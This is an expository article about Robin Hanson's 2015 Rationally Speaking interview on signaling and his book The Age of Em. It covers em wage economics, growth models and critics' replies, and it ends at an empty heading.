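# Robin Hanson, the Rationally Speaking podcast and The Age of Em

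## Hanson's interview on Rationally Speaking and his book

Robin Hanson is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. His 2016 book *The Age of Em: Work, Love, and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* forecasts an economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson was also a guest on episode 135 of *Rationally Speaking*, an interview podcast hosted by Julia Galef, released on 31 May 2015, a year before the book came out. According to Rationally Speaking's *Most human behavior is signaling* (2015), the episode is about why people really go to school, shop and seek medical care. Listings of the show contain no 2016 episode about *The Age of Em*.

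### The episode record

The listings for episodes 135 to 223, which run from May 2015 to December 2018, include no interview about the book. My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Rationally Speaking Podcast* covers every episode from November 2014 to 10 July 2016, including the weeks when the book and most of its early reviews came out. Hanson appears in it once, in episode 135. The guest biography for that episode mentions his blog and his work on markets where people bet on future events, but not brain emulation. PodM8's listing of episodes 184 to 203, from May 2017 to March 2018, does not include him either.

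There is less evidence for other years. My Podcast Data has seven episodes from 2021, none of them with Hanson. EA Forum's biography *Julia Galef* names past guests and gives references for each, with three for the economist Bryan Caplan and one for Hanson. This is consistent with a single appearance, but he could have made a second one before November 2014 or in 2019 or 2020. An appearance in either period could not have been a 2016 interview about the book.

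Hanson keeps a list of his media appearances, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, which has a separate heading for *The Age of Em*, but Galef's name does not appear under it. This is weak evidence, because Hanson also left the 2015 interview out of the sections on medicine and on miscellaneous topics, where it would belong.

### Hanson, Galef and the show

Hanson came to economics late. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, he has master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and he spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford center that studied humanity's long-run prospects, until it closed in 2024. He writes the blog *Overcoming Bias*.

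Galef studied statistics at Columbia University and worked as a freelance journalist. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches techniques for reasoning and making decisions. When 80,000 Hours published *Julia Galef on making humanity more rational, what EA does wrong* in 2017, she was investigating why experts disagree. She started *Rationally Speaking* in 2010 with the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci as co-host. Pigliucci left in April 2015, and Hanson was the guest on the third episode that Galef hosted alone.

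### What the book is about

Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular human brain in fine detail and running a model of it on a computer, so that the model behaves as the original person would. Hanson calls each running emulation an "em" and treats it as a person and a worker.

Nobody can yet emulate a human brain on a computer. A scanner would have to record the brain's cells, their types and their connections. For each type of cell, neuroscientists would need a model of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing ones and how it changes as the brain learns. A computer would then have to run all the cell models together at a useful speed. The builders would not need a theory of how a brain produces thoughts. If each part of the model handles signals the way the matching cell did, the whole should respond the way the person did, with the same memories, skills and temperament. The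 emulation, or "em", would have no biological body, and would live in a virtual world or act through a robot.

An em is also software, and most of the book's economics follows from that. An employer who has found one excellent worker can copy that worker, training included, as many times as there are computers to run the copies. Hanson concludes that competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of keeping an em running. He also assumes that emulation will work before other kinds of software can match human workers. From these assumptions, he uses textbook results from economics and several other fields to work out how ems would live. He presents the result as a forecast, regardless of whether people would want to live in that world.

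### The 2015 interview

Signaling means acting to show others one's qualities or loyalties, whatever reason one gives. An act works as a signal only if it is easier for people who have the quality than for people who lack it; otherwise everyone would do it and it would show nothing. In the interview, Hanson claims that the motives behind many everyday choices evolved mainly to shape what other people think of us. He later estimated, in Conversations with Tyler's *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), that signaling accounts for well over 90 percent of behavior in a rich society.

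Galef's *Most human behavior is signaling* (2015) begins with the puzzle that people do many things that would look odd to most other animals, and usually explain them by what they learn or how their health benefits, often without solid evidence of either. Students, for example, are usually said to go to school to acquire knowledge. On Hanson's account, the time, effort and money they spend there also signal intelligence, which would explain why a degree could be worth having even to someone who never uses what the courses taught. The most familiar case is shopping, where an expensive watch can work as a signal because other people see it, even though it tells the time no better than a cheap one.

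Hardly anyone enrolls in college thinking "this will make me look clever," but Hanson argues that his theory does not depend much on conscious thoughts like this. An excerpt posted by the blog Cognitive Strain (June 2015), almost certainly from this episode, discusses young men who want to be rock stars. Some want to attract women, while many others love rock music. Both motives lead to the same behavior and results, and natural selection works on results, so evolution could have given people a liking for activities that happen to impress others. This makes the theory more believable but harder to test, because what people say about their motives can no longer count against it.

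Hanson and Galef argued over the example of medicine. Suppose a man's mother falls ill. He wants her and the rest of the family to see that he cares, so he pays for treatment and sits with her at the hospital. For that purpose, the treatment has to be visible and costly, and whether it works better than a cheaper one matters much less. If most people behave like this, a society will buy more medicine than its health requires, and the extra medicine will do little for health. People will also show little interest in private information about how well a treatment or hospital performs, because a fact that nobody else sees doesn't show that they care. Hanson thinks we observe both a weak link between medicine and health and patients who pass up information about quality.

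Galef was not persuaded that signaling was needed to explain why patients ignore success rates. She argued, in remarks Hanson later quoted in *Error Is Not Simple* on Overcoming Bias, that people are bad at probability and "don't really feel the difference" between a 5 percent and an 8 percent chance of failure. They are also superstitious, and half believe that a risk they do not think about cannot hurt them. She would have expected people to neglect the information even if nobody ever used medicine to show they cared. An observation supports a theory only to the extent that the theory makes it more likely than the alternatives do, so if ordinary human error already predicts that patients will ignore success rates, their doing so is no reason to believe in signaling. More broadly, she worried that signaling is a complicated theory and thought that one should try simpler ones first.

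Hanson agreed about simplicity but disagreed about which theory is simple. One of the excerpts on Cognitive Strain reads, "The simplest explanation for almost anything anywhere is randomness." Almost every explanation of data has a systematic part and a random part, and one can always shrink the systematic part until everything is noise. For example, particular forces put each rock in a pile where it lies, but an observer who does not know those forces calls the arrangement random, which is adequate as long as nobody needs the details. Because the noise explanation is always available, its simplicity alone is not a reason to accept it.

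In the Overcoming Bias post, Hanson added that the error theory predicts that people will consume the wrong amount of medicine, but not whether they will consume too much or too little. People seem to spend too little on energy-efficient light bulbs and too much on medicine, and they neglect information about doctors while eagerly following news they will never use. Adding conformity explains why neighbors behave alike, but not why elderly women in Miami, for example, should settle on too much medicine. For each such fact, the error theory needs an extra assumption that people happen to make that particular mistake. Hanson argued that these assumptions make it more complex than a signaling theory that explains the same facts with a few core ideas.

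A calculation with made-up numbers shows how strong this argument could be. Suppose people reliably spend too much or too little in each of ten areas of life. If the cause were pure error, each direction would have a probability of one half, so the probability of the ten observed directions would be (1/2)^10, or about 1 in 1,000. If the cause were signaling, and each observed direction had a probability of 0.8, the probability of all ten would be 0.8^10, or about 1 in 9, which is about 110 times higher. Someone who initially thought signaling a hundred times less likely than error would now consider the two about equally likely.

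The argument depends on the 0.8, though. A theorist who already knows that rich societies spend heavily on medicine can shape a signaling theory to fit, and the theory then deserves much less credit than if it had predicted the pattern in advance. Hanson's reply also works better against Galef's point that people are bad at probability than against her point that they refuse to think about risks. People who are bad at probability could err either way, but people who refuse to think about risks will consistently show too little interest in a surgeon's failure rate, which is what Hanson wanted signaling to explain. That refusal doesn't explain the overspending, or why, by Hanson's account, the overspending is greatest in rich societies and among women and the elderly. Galef would need further biases to explain those patterns, while Hanson would need to show that his few core ideas predict them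 without extra assumptions. He conceded that the full story takes a few pages, was not sure he had convinced her, and thought he might have done better by going straight to the detailed data.

Hanson developed these ideas further with Kevin Simler in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), a book about hidden motives, and the interview relates to that book. Galef returned to the topic of schooling in February 2018, when she interviewed Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, about *The Case Against Education*.

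The show's summary of the episode, the guest biography, the published excerpts and Hanson's follow-up post do not mention ems or his coming book. Before repeating a remark about ems attributed to this interview, readers can check the full transcript, which is linked from the Rationally Speaking episode page.

The argument about simplicity is still relevant to *The Age of Em*. Hanson objected to the error theory on the grounds that every added assumption makes the whole less likely, and the same objection applies to a detailed forecast. If a forecast has ten steps, each 90 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent. How seriously one should take the book therefore depends largely on how much of it relies on long chains of this kind and how much follows from one or two assumptions.

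### Interviews about the book

Hanson gave dozens of interviews about *The Age of Em* in 2016. These four, all from the George Mason University list, suit different listeners:

- Michael Cerullo interviewed him for the Brain Preservation Foundation on 2 June 2016. The foundation promotes research into preserving brains, so this is a natural place to start for someone whose doubts are about the technology.
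- James Pethokoukis had him on the *Political Economy* podcast on 13 June and published a written question-and-answer piece on the blog AEIdeas the next day. The written version is convenient for quoting.
- Garrett Petersen's *Economics Detective* podcast of 14 June takes up whole brain emulation and humanity's future on a show about economics, the discipline on which the book's main argument rests.
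- Katrina Stanton, Eneasz Brodski and Steven Zuber spoke to him on *The Bayesian Conspiracy* on 28 September. Theirs is a podcast about rationality, and of the four it is the nearest to the conversation with Galef that listeners may have been hoping to find.

In a later interview, on The Jim Rutt Show in July 2019, Hanson explains emulation and why he expects em wages to fall close to subsistence. A rough transcript is available.

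## Why emulated workers would earn little more than their running costs

Hanson derives low em wages from five premises. Copying a trained em costs very little. Factories can mass-produce the computers that ems run on. Employers compete with one another, and so do clans, the groups of ems copied from the same original human. Some capable ems will accept low pay. No authority limits copying.

If all five hold, an employer gains from adding another copy whenever its work is worth more than the hardware, energy and cooling it uses. Each extra worker adds a little less value than the one before, because employers fill the most valuable jobs first and more workers then share the same buildings and machines. Employers keep adding copies until this added value, which economists call the marginal product, falls to an em's running cost. Wages fall with it, because an employer who pays less than the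 marginal product loses workers to rivals, and one who pays more loses money.

Hanson calls such wages Malthusian in a passage that Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, an economics site, in June 2016. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Rich countries escaped this because their output grew faster than people could raise and train children. A copied em is already a trained adult, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories make computers.

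### The contract lawyer

Hanson first made the argument in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), where he calls ems "uploads". He imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and does not care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would have her training but none of her possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find its life worth living. If lawyers' wages are high enough, even a copy that starts out owing the price of its computer could earn that much.

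She and her copies keep agreeing as long as the wage stays above their minimum, so pay for contract lawyers falls to near the lowest wage any such upload will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers in total, a large fraction of them copies of one woman.

Wages would still fall close to running costs if most people refused low pay. In an ordinary labor market, someone willing to work for very little can fill only one job, so employers have to pay enough to attract others. An upload can be copied to fill every job in her trade. Hanson's argument therefore requires only a few willing uploads, but enough that they can't conspire to keep wages up.

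### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a trade employs 1,000 workers, and one more would add $30 an hour. An em costs $12 an hour to run, with $10 going to hardware rent and $2 to energy and cooling. Employers keep making copies until one more worker adds only $12 an hour. If the amount one more worker adds halves each time the number of workers quadruples, while the buildings, machines and land stay the same, copying stops at 6,250 workers. If hardware rent then halves to $5, an em costs $7 an hour to run, and copying starts again.

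| | Before copying | Hardware at $10 | Hardware at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 1,000 | 6,250 | about 18,400 |
| Hourly wage | $30 | $12 | $7 |
| Total output per hour | $60,000 | $150,000 | about $257,000 |
| Total wages per hour | $30,000 | $75,000 | about $129,000 |
| Left for owners of buildings, machines and land | $30,000 | $75,000 | about $129,000 |

Output more than quadruples while the wage falls by about three quarters. More buildings would raise the marginal product for a time, but employers would then add copies until it fell back to $7, leaving more ems at the same pay.

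A human in this trade competes with ems who do equally good work, so her wage also falls to $7. If food and rent cost her $10 for each hour she works, she can no longer live on her wage. But suppose the original workers own equal shares of the buildings, machines and land, and hers is a thousandth. That share earns her $30 an hour at first and about $129 at the end, so her total income rises from $60 to about $136 an hour.

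### The growth model

Hanson announced a formal version of the argument in 1998. The full paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard equation for output:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Each input's exponent measures its effect on output, so 1 percent more labor raises output by about α percent. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Hanson then sets L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is labor by machines that can replace a human. The machines in U compete with human workers, while ordinary computers make them more productive.

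While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers (U), and the wage is αY/H, which rises with output per person, as wages have in the industrial era. Meanwhile, the price of a computer, P, keeps falling. An investor will hold a computer only if it earns enough to cover the interest on its price and the value it loses as newer ones get cheaper. If I is the interest rate and p is the yearly rate at which computer prices fall, that amount is (I + p)P per year. Once machine workers are worth building, investors shift money between M and U until both earn the same. The wage then also equals (I + p)P, so if I and p are steady, it falls as fast as the price of computers.

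The model also gives growth rates. With a for the growth of general technology and h for the growth of the human population, they are:

Before machine workers: (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, with technology growing 1 percent a year, population growing 1.5 percent a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Before machine workers are introduced, output grows 4.3 percent a year and doubles in 16 years. Afterward, it grows 45 percent a year and doubles in 18 months. The wage halves every two years, so the number of machine workers has to grow about 80 percent a year, much faster than output.

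The predicted speed of growth is sensitive to the model's assumptions. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, so that the human exponent stays at 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages can keep rising. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering that exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the model has no steady growth rate. This sensitivity makes the model a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow.

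Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) explains why two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence against his prediction. It pictures human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. When machines take over a task, some workers lose their jobs, but the remaining human tasks become more valuable, and so far the second effect has been larger. Emulations would be about as good as people at most tasks, so they would take over a wide range of work almost at once and leave few human tasks to gain in value.

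### How fast the economy would double

In *The Age of Em* Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so, far faster than in the model. He bases this on the time factories now take to produce their own mass and on the history of growth. According to the Spectrum figures, the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming population about every 900 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and then 60-fold with industry.

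Hanson infers from this that the next doubling time would be a week to a month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months, so his pattern allows for slower growth than he states. He says in the book that such predictions rest on "poorly understood empirical regularities taken from only a few data points." The growth paper also cites his earlier projection from the same kind of data, which gave a median date of about 2025 for a switch to doubling every year or two. He attached large uncertainties to it, and the date has passed without such a switch. The factory estimate doesn't depend on history, but an economy also needs mines, power lines and transport, which now take years to build.

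Monthly doubling is thus much less secure than low wages, which require only that the supply of ems can outrun the demand for them.

### Competition between clans

Software costs almost nothing to copy but often sells for far more, because its owner decides who may copy it. A clan that was much better than its rivals at some job could likewise make few copies and charge a high price for each. Hanson noted in 1994 that some families of copies might centralize such decisions, partly to recover the cost of training.

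He relies on rivals to limit this. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 humans have become competing ems and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to em minds. That bound is loose, since four times the $12 in the worked example is $48, more than workers earned before anyone made a copy. Pay would be low by today's standards only if computing were also very cheap. If an em cost $1 an hour to run, even a fourfold markup would leave its wage at $4 an hour.

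Competition would also remove most of the extra pay for talent. Lawyers earn more than janitors partly because fewer people can do legal work, but a good emulated lawyer would be as easy to copy as a good emulated janitor. Hanson therefore expects employers to hire relatively more lawyers, and wage differences to mainly cover the cost of training.

### Bans, minimum wages and slavery

A government could cap the number of copies or set a minimum wage for ems. Hanson replies that modest enforcement would achieve only modest limits, and that stricter limits would need close worldwide surveillance. A country that allowed copying would also pull ahead quickly. At the growth rates in his model, its economy would grow about 90-fold in ten years, while one without machine workers would grow by about half.

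In the Overcoming Bias post *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson warns that a high minimum wage for ems could encourage slavery. If an em costs $10 a year to run but the law keeps wages at $100, anyone who secretly copies an em and forces the copy to work gains $90 a year. Hanson compares this with Russia, where, according to the economist Paul Krugman, landowners tied peasants to the land once labor became scarce and free workers could have demanded high wages.

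Hidden slavery is probably the weaker of these replies. The book's em cities are so hot that cooling and transport pipes take up about half their volume, so inspectors could hardly miss one. Secret operations would have to stay too small to set wages for a whole economy. A country that hosted ems openly would be much harder to stop. Still, an agreement among the few countries able to make the hardware might hold for some time. Hanson's forecast is compatible with that, since he says he describes what is likely "if no special effort is made to avoid it."

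In 1994 Hanson advised taxing uploads and copies instead of forbidding them, and giving the money to people who lose their wages. He admitted that, if each copy is counted separately, this would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also thought delay would make the outcome less equal, because hardware would be cheaper by the time uploading began, so copies of the first few dozen people could fill almost every job before anyone else got started.

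In his June 2016 review in Washington Monthly, the political scientist Henry Farrell doubted that social evolution quickly finds efficient arrangements, though he did not predict a ban. He also found the book inconsistent on whether ems are free agents or slaves. He thought Hannu Rajaniemi's novels were a more plausible guide. In them, people who can copy minds can also reshape and break them, and they build vast hierarchies of exploitation.

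Slavery would not by itself undermine the wage forecast, because an owner would pay only an em's running cost, which is about what a free em would earn. Hanson argues that slavery would therefore bring little profit. But this argument doesn't consider owners who can alter an em's mind so that it works longer or never objects. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if drugs or torture were effective ways to change uploads' values, someone would likely use them, though he expected ordinary human variety to make this unnecessary. A ruler who controlled all copying could also stop making copies while an em's marginal product was still well above its running cost. Farrell's doubts therefore weaken the premise of open competition, and they weaken Hanson's picture of willing workers even more.

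### Scarce hardware, land and energy

It might be hard to build computers fast enough. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) puts the world's AI computing capacity in 2025 at about 10^22. By these estimates, that capacity could run between 10,000 and a million brains at human speed, or fewer if a detailed emulation needs more computing than the brain itself performs.

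A shortage of computers would limit the number of ems without making them better off. Because any em can be copied without limit, willing workers would far outnumber the computers available to run them, and their competition would drive up the rent on hardware. In the worked example, hardware would rent for as much as $28 instead of $10, and an em earning $30 would have nothing left after paying for hardware and energy. The gain would go to the owners of the computers. Scarce energy or land would likewise raise both the wage and the cost of staying alive.

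Humans could be hit harder, as Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains. Matthew Barnett wrote the piece for the research group Epoch AI. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers in every task, whether or not anyone copied it from a brain. He adds land, W, to the usual equation:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1

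Investors can add workers and machines but not land. If c is 0.1, each doubling of labor and capital together lowers the wage by about 7 percent, and ten doublings halve it. Better technology can offset this loss, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years. He doubts it can do so forever, because even 1 percent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129. Once innovation slows, machines that need less energy than a human body can keep working at wages too low to buy a person food. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

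He also answers the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. He says they may well find work, but we can't tell from the principle how much it will pay.

### Wages set by the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, finds a similar limit on wages. In his model, people or computers can do any task, and each task takes a certain amount of computing to match an hour of human work. In the long run, a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same work by computer. If a computer could do an hour of someone's job for $7 of computing, no employer would pay that person more than $7 an hour.

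Unlike Hanson, Restrepo concludes that total human wages would be higher than before AGI. If a group of workers left the AGI economy and produced things in the old way, they would make as much as before. If that economy was already efficient, their leaving could not raise total output, so their work in it must have been worth at least as much as their old wages. The argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the group also needs land, it has to outbid the AGI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, though he expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Hanson's exponents add up to less than one, so his model in effect contains a fixed input of this kind. Much of the disagreement is about whether the supply of such inputs can grow as fast as the number of machine workers.

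Labor's share of income goes to zero in Restrepo's model and rises in Hanson's book, but most of this apparent disagreement comes from accounting. Hanson counts ems as workers who earn wages and spend them on hardware, whereas Restrepo counts the payment for computing as income for the computers' owners.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* describes how humans could keep physical jobs for a long time, because moving about and handling objects come easily to people but may take enormous amounts of computing. This would protect human workers much less from competition with ems, because an emulated brain already has the skills for physical work. With a good robot body, it would need about as much computing to fix a pipe as to draft a contract.

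### Humans with and without capital

In the book, most humans live comfortably on their investments in the em economy. Their share of the world's wealth shrinks, but the total grows so fast that they get richer. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on Bet On It, Caplan says this makes Hanson's talk of robots "dominating the world" misleading. He thinks ems would dominate humans only in the way that ordinary employees dominate shareholders.

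That is a good description of people who own shares. If a $10,000 holding kept pace with an economy growing 45 percent a year, it would be worth about $900,000 after ten years. Someone with no savings would get nothing from that growth and would also lose their wage. In 1994 Hanson advised people to spread their savings widely, and proposed markets where they could swap part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. He conceded that many might not do it, and that governments often fail to find and compensate the losers from a change that benefits most people. Owners would also need their property to stay safe once they no longer did the work. Hanson expects the institutions that keep peace among ems to protect humans too, while Barnett does not rule out expropriation.

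### Whether low wages would mean misery

Even on subsistence wages, most ems would live and work in virtual reality without intense hunger, cold, illness or pain. Running an em's brain is the main expense, so pleasant surroundings could cost little extra. But Hanson also writes that most ems would work hard for at least half their waking hours and could barely afford to exist.

Reviewers disagreed about how well these ems would live. The blog Bayesian Investor thought most of them would be comfortable enough that treating them as poor people in need of charity seemed wrong. Caplan, in Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, expected their lives, if they were conscious at all, to be hard "if not hellish." A reader of Overcoming Bias argued that competition would push pay down to the cost of hardware. The market would then favor minds that would endure almost anything to avoid ending, including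 lives they thought barely better than death.

In his 1994 paper, Hanson expected selection to favor the ems who earned the best long-run return, and to remove only comforts that cost more than they added in productivity. Rest and friendship would survive if they made ems work better. Em welfare would then depend on how closely happiness and productivity go together. Hanson points out that productive people tend to be happier, but that may be partly because they earn more and can choose their work, and most ems would have neither advantage.

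Hanson also points out that nearly all animals, and nearly all humans until a few hundred years ago, lived near subsistence. Caplan replied on Econlib that this is no comfort, and asked readers to imagine a middle-class American's child destined to earn a subsistence wage. Even in pleasant surroundings, an em on such a wage can save little, and without savings it cannot pay for its hardware once its work is no longer wanted.

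## How a society of fast-running copies would live and work

Hanson makes several simplifying assumptions so that he can apply textbook social science to ems. He describes their world after they have become used to it, because people are harder to predict during an upheaval. As in his argument about wages, he assumes strong competition and little regulation. In a talk about the book, he said that economists who use supply and demand describe a world where "no one's in charge", which can produce results that nobody likes. He therefore forecasts the customs and the kinds of workers that competition would favor.

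He also assumes that engineers can start, stop, copy, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but can make only minor adjustments to how it thinks. Otherwise, he could learn little about ems from research on human workers. When nobody fully understands a present habit, he assumes it will continue. For example, he says in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with Andy Fitch, that ems will probably swear because people swear today.

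### The price of speed

Brain cells work slowly and in parallel, so engineers could speed up an emulation by giving it more processors. Twice the speed would cost about twice as much, up to a limit that *Scales*, a chapter of the book, estimates. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a computer needs 10,000 such steps to work out whether a neuron fires, it finishes in 15 billionths of a second, over a million times faster than the neuron. Expensive energy or cooling would lower the limit.

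Below the limit, a subjective hour, Hanson's term for an hour as the em experiences it, costs the same at any speed. A thousand subjective hours of thinking cost the same whether the em experiences them in one hour or in six weeks. Employers can therefore choose the speed that suits the job. In an early post on em speeds, Hanson expects bosses to run faster than their subordinates, because a fast mind can coordinate more tasks and out-think others in a negotiation. Ems who often talk to one another need similar speeds, so he expects most to run at a few standard speeds.

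The book's typical em runs about 1,000 times faster than a human, give or take a factor of four. What feels to it like 24 hours lasts 86 seconds for a human. If a human took two seconds to say good morning, the em would wait more than half an hour for the greeting to end. Even if the economy doubled every month, growth would seem slower to the em than it does to people today, because a month would feel like about 80 years.

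### Why fast ems would crowd together

Conversation becomes awkward when the delay before a reply is longer than the speakers' reaction time. If a human reacts in a tenth of a second, an em at 1,000 times human speed reacts in a ten-thousandth. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, and a signal has to go out and back, so two such ems can talk comfortably only if their hardware is at most 15 kilometers apart, which is also the figure in *The Age of Em*. Between New York and Los Angeles, the delay would feel to them like at least 26 seconds.

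Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few very dense cities. They could meet in virtual reality without moving their hardware, so traffic would no longer limit a city's size. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Seth Baum (2017) found some of the book's extrapolations strained. His example was Hanson's claim that clustering would still bring economic benefits, which cited a press article about Amazon's data centers. In *Baum on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that economists understand why cities form, and that most of those causes would remain while congestion fell.

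The signal-delay argument is better than the Amazon article, but it applies only to fast ems. At human speed the limit would be 15,000 kilometers, so colleagues could live almost anywhere on Earth. These ems would still share power and cooling, and Hanson thinks perhaps 20 percent would do physical work, but they would have less reason to crowd together. In another chapter, *Variations*, Hanson expects typical em speeds to fall slowly as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

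### Clans

Copies of one em can fill every job in her trade, so even a small advantage over her rivals could win her most of the market. Hanson estimates that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. He compares their members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists.

Each clan would know its members extremely well. An em could look at older copies in the same job to see how her career, or even her marriage, was likely to turn out. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families, and to use clans for finance, legal liability and politics. In *Book Review*, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2016) imagined a bar where two copies of Elon Musk drink together and a third serves them.

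### A working day with a spur

Suppose Ana is an em accountant who runs at 1,000 times human speed and costs $1 per subjective hour. She is about to see a client at nine o'clock when another client asks her to check some accounts, which will take an hour. She makes a spur, a copy that will exist only for this task. The spur remembers everything up to nine o'clock, including the decision to make a copy, and then finds that it is the one with the accounts to check. While Ana meets her client, the spur works for a subjective hour, or 3.6 seconds on an ordinary clock. It then sends her a list of errors and ends.

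The spur cost $1. Ana would have cost about $2 for the same work, because her hardware also has to run while she rests, and Hanson expects ems to work perhaps 12 hours a day. He estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three.

Hanson expects spurs to do most em work, but most of what a spur learns is lost. Ana's spur can mention in its report that the client records refunds in an odd way, but Ana gains no practice, and her next spur will be no more experienced than this one. If the client told the spur about his divorce, Ana won't remember it when they next meet. Hanson's solution to this second problem is to copy whole teams, whose members work together and then end or retire together.

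Spurs could also make a busy life feel leisurely. In Hanson's example, a plumber makes a thousand copies each morning. Each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. About 99 percent of the plumber's total running time goes to work, but the copy that continues remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays.

### A death or a forgotten afternoon

Hanson compares a spur to someone at a party who has taken a drug that will erase the evening from memory. Toward the end, the guest could think "I'm about to die," because nobody tomorrow will remember being here, or he could think that he will just forget the party. Hanson predicts that spurs will take the second view because a competitive world would select ems who hold it. He doesn't claim that the view is philosophically correct.

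Selection would favor this attitude even if ending a spur were as bad as killing a person, so the ems' acceptance would not show that it was harmless. The analogy also leaves out that the guest's brain carries on after the party, while the spur's emulation stops, and Ana was busy elsewhere during its hour. If survival requires only that someone with the same memories and character lives on, the guest loses an evening and the spur an hour. If it requires the same brain to keep working, only the guest survives. Even on the first view, ending a copy that has lived apart for years destroys much more than an hour.

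An em who doesn't want to end could retire to a slower speed. At a thousandth of human speed, it would need about a millionth of the processing that a typical em uses. But storing its mind still takes memory, so below some speed, slowing down further saves almost nothing. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate of that speed as a ten-billionth of human speed. At that rate, one second of experience would take over 300 years. Hanson expects the whole em era to last only a year or two, so an em retired at that speed would experience almost nothing before the era ended.

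### Would employers choose docile ems?

In his June 2016 review, Caplan (2016) asked why employers who could copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and never complain. He argued that if they did, most of the book's social detail would be roughly the opposite of the truth. A month later, Caplan (2016) wrote that most ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality", because neither people nor legal systems would regard them as human.

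Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the few hundred most productive people alive are the best guide to ems, and that threats of pain don't motivate those people. He accepted that ems might be somewhat more submissive than today's workers. But he argued that we still understand the men of the United States, France and Germany between 1820 and 1850 by analogy with ourselves, even though they worked 68 to 75 hours a week.

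Caplan answered on Econlib that research on motivation mostly covers workers who can quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and they built a bomb quickly under threat of death. Owners would also know from other copies how much an em could do, so they could set harsh targets without punishing workers for missing impossible ones.

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson pointed out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would have to expect decent treatment, unless someone killed them against their will. This gives early volunteers some bargaining power, but a promise made to them protects later copies only if a court will enforce it, and Caplan doubts that a court would.

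Caplan is right that today's star performers are an imperfect guide. Employers would need only a few hundred people out of billions, so they could look for an unusual combination of brilliance and obedience. Between two equally able workers, an owner would prefer the one who needs less supervision. But Caplan has not shown that people who are both brilliant and obedient exist in jobs that require initiative. Hanson asked him to name some, and complained that he cited no research showing that robot-like workers are the most productive.

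### Would work strip away what is human?

Alexander worried more about what employers would do to ems after choosing them than about whom they would choose. Employers could give an em the effect of a stimulant in one part of its brain, without harming a body, and reload a saved copy if anything went wrong. They could also control its reward center, the part of the brain that produces pleasure, so that it wanted to think only about its task. He saw this as a step toward the "Ascended Economy", an idea he drew from the writer Nick Land, in which automated companies trade with one another and no people are left to benefit.

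In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that many of the traits Alexander expected employers to remove are useful at work. Breaks make even well-motivated people more productive, a wandering mind can notice problems outside the immediate task, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. He also rejected the idea that a life devoted to work has little value. Alexander had a demanding full-time job and wrote long essays in his spare time, and Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of him, largely unchanged.

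These are good reasons to think that crude changes would backfire, but they are less convincing against precise changes, which might remove a worker's wish to quit and preserve their curiosity. Hanson answers that brains are too complex to redesign, and *Variations* predicts that the range of possible adjustments will grow slowly and perhaps add little value. But researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies, as Alexander pointed out. At 1,000 times human speed, each researcher would also have a thousand years to work in every calendar year. Hanson has to assume that em minds would stay hard to alter despite all this research.

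### Should anyone create this world?

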